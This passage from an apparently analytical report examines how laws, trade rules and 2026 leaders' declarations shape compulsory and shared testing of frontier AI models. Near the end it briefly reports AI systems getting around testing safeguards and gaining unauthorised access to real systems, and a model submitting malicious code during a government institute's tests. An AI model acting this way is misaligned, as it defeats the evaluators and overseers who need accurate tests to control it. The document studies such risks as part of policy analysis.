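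| California's frontier AI law | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| American federal testing framework | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | None | In operation |
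| Britain | Nothing under a law specific to frontier models | None | No statute |

### Federal requests and the lack of a British law

Developers can legally refuse to take part in the American federal framework, which covers only tests of hacking ability. President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June 2026, and officials finished it by their deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc reported.

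The White House's September 2026 accord was not an act of Congress either, so it could not by itself create a statutory duty to test models or a fine for refusing. In October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. The legal force of that demand is harder to judge. A task force cannot create a general legal duty by announcing one, so the administration would need a power that Congress had already granted to punish a company that didn't report. It has some strong ones, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

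American developers may therefore have more to fear from an informal federal request than from California's written law. But companies and foreign institutes cannot predict how the administration will use these powers, which do not require anyone to follow a common testing method.

Britain has no law that requires developers to test frontier models or show them to its institute, so it has no legal duty to attach the network's guidance to. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to AI companies. British ministers have concentrated on an international agreement instead.

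### How trade law favours international standards

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could help common tests to spread. It requires member governments that regulate a product to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Rules that follow the standards are harder for other governments to challenge as unnecessary restrictions on trade. The agreement also encourages governments to accept one another's test results when they trust the laboratories.

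Peru used this duty against the EU in a dispute over tinned fish. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while a voluntary international food standard let sellers use it for other species if they added a description, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that trade law required the EU to use the standard as a basis for its rules, and the EU changed them.

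The network's guidance would probably not qualify as an international standard in this sense. The agreement requires the body behind a standard to be open to the relevant organisations of all WTO members, and the network has ten members. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the separate agreement behind it only by invitation. The institutes would therefore need a more open organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to adopt their methods. That would also give Chinese experts a say, since China belongs to ISO but not to the network.

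It is also unclear how far these rules cover AI. The agreement applies to goods, and WTO members have not settled whether a model that customers use over the internet is a good or a service. The rules for services give international standards less weight.

National security is the larger obstacle. The agreement accepts it as a legitimate reason for technical rules, and WTO law generally lets governments take measures they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether the conditions for this exception existed, but the United States insists that each government decides for itself. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. Trade law may therefore help align tests of ordinary reliability, but it is much less likely to stop a government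 from using its own tests for hacking or biological weapons.

### From a recommendation to a fine

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. In its July 2026 guidance, the network recommends tuning the instructions on most of the test questions and keeping the rest for the final score. A hypothetical case shows how this advice could lead to a fine.

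A developer with a turnover of €20 billion gives its new model 100 hacking tasks with basic instructions. The model completes 30. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards only at 50%, so the developer releases the model without them. The AI Office then runs the same tasks using the method the network recommends. Its testers use 75 tasks to improve the instructions and the other 25 for the final score. The model completes 15 of the 25, or 60%.

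Ideally, a standards body would by then have turned the recommendation into a technical standard. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A developer that uses another method has to show that it is adequate. No such standard yet contains the network's advice, which is only five months old, but the step is realistic. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed in 2024 to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard, and the European standards body ETSI published a specification based on the code about a year later.

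Without a standard, the AI Office would have to rely on the code of practice. Signatories must use "state-of-the-art" elicitation and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer that followed the network's best-practice guidance might still fall short. Outsiders can already check some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported with the code's requirement, looking for details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. The AI Office can also demand details that developers do not publish.

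The Commission could next order stronger safeguards or open proceedings. It would send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It could then fine the developer up to €600 million for breaching Article 55. The network's advice would help the Commission argue that the developer's test was inadequate, though ignoring that advice would not itself be an offence.

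The developer would have a reasonable defence, because a model that completes 45% of such tasks on average would complete 15 or more out of 25 about one time in ten by chance. The Commission would be wise to run many more tasks before defending a large fine in court.

| Link | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The network recommends a method | Yes, as voluntary guidance |
| A standards body adopts it | No |
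| The EU recognises the standard as a way to comply | The legal mechanism exists, but there is no such standard to recognise |
| The AI Office asks how a developer tested its model | Yes, and it has begun to send formal requests |
| The Commission tests the model itself | The power exists, but it has not announced a compulsory test |
| The Commission fines the developer | The power exists, but it has not announced a fine |

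### A treaty without common tests

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. They must have measures to identify and reduce risks and, "where appropriate", require tests before a system's first use. The convention does not specify a test or a pass mark, and it does not rely on the institutes' methods.

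Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU have all signed the AI convention, though signing alone does not make them parties. Governments can therefore negotiate treaty duties on AI without first agreeing on how to measure a model. They did so partly by leaving out the most difficult subjects. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies. A treaty that required the same hacking test everywhere would have to cover both national security activities and private companies.

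### Which came first

The institutes' cooperation did not produce the EU's AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced their institutes and almost a year before the network's launch. This binding law gave the network its most powerful member, the AI Office, which the EU created to carry out the Act.

The other laws also had mostly domestic origins. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the network launched, but legislators had been debating AI bills for several years. California passed its law after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, and New York's final text borrowed heavily from California's.

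The institutes had more influence on the details of the testing requirements. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, proposed to take account of standards or metrics developed by AI safety institutes. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair for the final code's safety chapter, had helped to found the British institute. This fits Peter Haas's account of expert influence, because specialists helped to decide how developers should test models after politicians had made testing mandatory.

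The EU and California both let developers set their own risk limits, and no law yet makes a model's release depend on a score that several institutes have agreed to use. Neofunctionalists could still argue that spillover is only now beginning, because the AI Act gives one member, the EU, a reason to care when the institutes' scores differ, and gives developers a reason to ask for a single method. The theory would face a serious test if the AI Office restricted an American model that CAISI had found acceptable. The EU and the US might then want a common way to settle the disagreement, or Washington might decide that its institute should stop helping to write the tests.

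## Leaders' calls in 2026 for compulsory testing and an international body

In September 2026, heads of government began to call for measures that the institutes had never requested in their joint work, including compulsory tests before release and an international standards body. It would be good evidence of spillover if leaders wanted these measures because shared testing had proved inadequate, but they mostly gave other reasons in public. They were also much more cautious about what they promised to do themselves.

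### The September Call for Control

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels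 of ability.

The first request is weaker than it sounds because the signatories addressed it to companies. None promised to pass a law, and a company can drop a test that only its own protocol requires. The request also added little for the Commission and the EU's member states, since the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models.

The plan for the institution is similarly vague. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or merely helping governments compare test results. According to the English text, the institution would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so states would presumably decide for themselves what to do next. A Norwegian news agency summary, reproduced in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), describes the institution as summoning states that cross the limits,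 which sounds much more like holding a government to account. Schuman's 1950 proposal was far more specific, since it named two industries and an authority whose decisions would bind governments.

When the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal like the Call would change, he agreed that the question was fair. He said a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research, so Norway has little choice but to use whatever diplomatic and political means it has.

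### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

Some of their proposals were close to the institutes' work. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and assessing their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.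 Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He went further than the executives by calling for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

The governments disagreed about whether to have common rules. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises their positions. The French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative supported human control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

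The Security Council is one of the few bodies that can impose legal duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States rejected international controls at the meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and Russia preferred national controls. Either could block a binding resolution, so the Council is an unlikely place to create the institution that Støre and Stubb had in mind.

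### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which gives the institutes' network a role. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise that the network can help to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test tools and results.

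The institutes' pilot exercise showed how much work it takes to explain why three laboratories get different scores for one model. A standard format would make at least some of the causes visible. But the signatories set no deadline and did not say who would design the format or decide what counts as sensitive. A government could reasonably withhold most results on hacking or biological weapons, and the repository would then contain mainly results about less serious risks.

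The promises about outside testing contain more exceptions. Developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could have signed these promises in August and still withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute in September without clearly violating them. The promise to build in ways of shutting down models is firmer and covers training and internal use as well as public release.

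The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", and this commitment could matter more than the rest of the text. Where a country already has such standards in law, it adds only a political promise to an existing duty. But because authorities can recognise standards instead of writing their own, a small country could adopt the network's methods or rely on a standard from abroad. That would still not amount to mutual recognition of test results.

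The published texts differ slightly on verification. The version from the Netherlands and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas where leaders want quick results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it there. The difference may only be left over from an earlier draft, but verification is one of the harder things for governments to agree on.

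CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Paris Call as too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the signatories did not set shared risk limits. The Paris Call mentions the September statement with approval but omits its signatories' two most ambitious requests, mandatory testing before release and a new institution. These may have been left out because companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments.

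### Which network members signed

The table compares the network's members with the first signatories of the Call for Control and with the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call, dated 10 November.

| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |
| France | No | Yes |
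| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the ten members had therefore supported at least one of the two statements, but only Canada had supported both. France and Britain each had their own initiative to promote, which may be why they stayed off the September list. That list also grew, so some entries in the first column may have changed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number at about 30 by 2 November.

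The Paris list changed within a day. Canada's version has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also drops the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies instead of ten.

The more serious gaps are the United States and China, which signed neither statement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral did, while Google and Meta did not. Anthropic's and OpenAI's signatures are valuable because the two companies build some of the most capable models. But both are American, and the White House had shown in September that it could interrupt what they share with a foreign institute.

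### The Manchester Compact and American opposition

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction.

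The G20's great advantage over the institutes' network is that China is a member. The United States, Russia and India are members too. But the G20 decides by consensus, so the most reluctant government can limit the text of a declaration to what it already accepts, and the declarations are not legally binding.

Haas thought a skilled mediator could overcome this problem by linking issues, and Britain will be unusually well placed to try. It will chair the G20 while coordinating the institutes' network, and its own institute has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other government body. Britain might, for example, offer help with testing to countries that support independent checks. But it has less to offer the United States, which can test its own companies' models.

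Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter (December 2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. Waiting may help Britain avoid rules that later clash with an international agreement. It also means Britain will ask other governments to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require of developers.

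American support looks doubtful. In early November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

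These remarks are more consistent than they first appear. Trump's administration has been willing to control AI companies, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic. It seems to object more to general rules that would bind its own decisions or slow American companies than to government power itself. Washington might therefore accept a compact on reporting incidents that left the details to each country, but it would almost certainly reject a foreign right to inspect American models.

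### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI directly, outside the network. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need a common test to agree on this, and the agreement gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

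Commercial rivalry has also come up in the talks since then. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials used talks in July to defend distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, as a standard technique. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale. One was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 the American and British institutes had tested in July.

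This dispute makes joint testing harder. To run the same test under the same settings, the two countries would have to share some of their methods, and American officials would worry about what else Chinese laboratories learned. Amodei's suggestion of a narrow ban on biological weapons is more realistic, partly because both countries have already renounced such weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. But that treaty has no inspection system, and governments spent years in the 1990s trying to negotiate one before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The two governments could agree on AI and biological weapons without the institutes, and would need the institutes' methods mainly if they also agreed to check each other's models.

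### Where the commitments stand

Most of what leaders promised in 2026 falls on the first two of the six steps of authority. They mentioned the higher steps mainly as tasks for others or topics for later talks.

| Commitment or proposal | Step as worded | Step it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control: testing before release | None, since it is a request to companies | 4, if legislatures require common tests |
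| Call for Control: common standards and incident reports | 1 | 2, if governments run the same tests |
| Call for Control: an international institution | None, since states would only explore it | 5 or 6, depending on its powers |
| Paris Call: a common framework for evaluation | 2, as an aim | 4, if national laws rely on it |
| Paris Call: findings in a standard format | 1 | 3, if governments start to accept one another's results |
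| Paris Call: compliance with national standards | 4 only where a law already relies on common tests | 4 in more countries |
| Manchester Compact | None, since it is still a proposal | 1, or 5 if governments turned it into a treaty |
| Britain and Norway: sharing of testing practice | None yet, since the ministers would only explore it | 1, or 2 if their institutes run common tests |

The last row comes from the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Narayan and Micaelsen committed to explore several areas of cooperation. One was for Britain's institute and its partner, AI Norway, to share good practice in testing and what they know about advanced models. The ministers added that their statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Norway had led the call for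 mandatory testing seven weeks earlier, but in this statement it promised only to explore practical cooperation of the sort the institutes already have.

### What prompted the leaders

Leaders' sudden interest has two main explanations. The neofunctionalist explanation is that institutes, companies and officials found voluntary testing inadequate and pressed governments for more authority. The other is that incidents and new AI abilities frightened leaders, who would have reacted in much the same way if the institutes had never worked together.

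The best evidence on the Call for Control favours the second explanation. In *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), an interview published by Digi.no on 16 September, Støre said that the heads of three large American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own businesses. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He was therefore in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response. The week before, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and more than 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow down.

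Støre and Stubb published the Call five days after the interview. Its signatories cite the same warnings, as well as AI systems that had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They do not mention conflicting test results or duplicated work, the problems that a neofunctionalist would expect shared testing to expose. Støre's account deserves a good deal of weight because it came before the Call and matches its text, although politicians choose the reasons they give in public and he was only one of the signatories.

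The request for "sufficient access" for evaluators is a possible exception. British newspapers had reported by 9 September that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute, so the drafters could have had that case in mind. They could not have been reacting to Politico's report about the White House, which came out three days after the Call. Britain itself was not among the first signatories.

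Four of the nine countries in the network (44%) signed at the start, compared with 16 of the other 184 UN members (about 9%). This difference is weak evidence that working in the network makes governments want stronger rules, because governments that set up AI institutes were already more interested in AI than most and would probably have been more likely to sign anyway. Norway, which helped to start the initiative, does not belong to the network.

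Demands for an international body are also older than the institutes. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency the following month. Britain and the United States launched their institutes that November. The idea therefore did not depend on shared testing, although testing might have made leaders take it more seriously.

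The Paris Call gives neofunctionalists more evidence. Its signatories want comparable results and common methods, which the institutes had spent two years showing are hard to achieve. The signatories also named the institutes' network as part of the solution. Companies were involved too, as Haas would have expected, and some had practical reasons to be. A developer that already pays for careful tests would want its rivals to pay for them too. The governments in Paris also recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give companies legal certainty. But Altman and Amodei argued at the UN mainly from the dangers of AI, and it is hard to tell how much commercial interest motivated their requests.

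Both explanations could be partly right. Fear would explain why leaders acted in September 2026, and the institutes' work would help explain why they asked for evaluation standards rather than, for example, a limit on computing power. This fits Peter Haas's account of expert influence. In his account, the institutes only need to have a workable proposal ready when politicians start looking for one, which is much less than spillover requires of them.

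The institutes may also have contributed to the fear. In July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during the British institute's tests. The September signatories described this kind of behaviour, though there is no public evidence that they had this case in mind. If they did, testing influenced them by revealing a danger. That would not be spillover in Lindberg's sense, because the danger would not show that voluntary testing had fallen short.

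Private documents could settle much of this. The neofunctionalist account would have strong support if an institute asked its minister for legal access before September because companies had refused it, or if network staff proposed the common framework in early drafts of the Paris Call. The case for direct alarm would be much stronger if the drafts came from leaders' offices and the institutes saw them only at the end. Neither the institutes' advice to ministers nor the drafts are public, so the lack of any request for new powers in the institutes' joint publications counts only slightly against the neofunctionalist account.

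Leaders' behaviour in 2027 should help show whether fear or spillover is the main cause of their calls. If it is fear, their interest will probably rise after each serious incident and fade in quiet months, much as European governments have often deepened integration only in a crisis. Spillover should produce steadier pressure from people who use the test results, such as a regulator that has to explain why it approved a model another institute considers dangerous.
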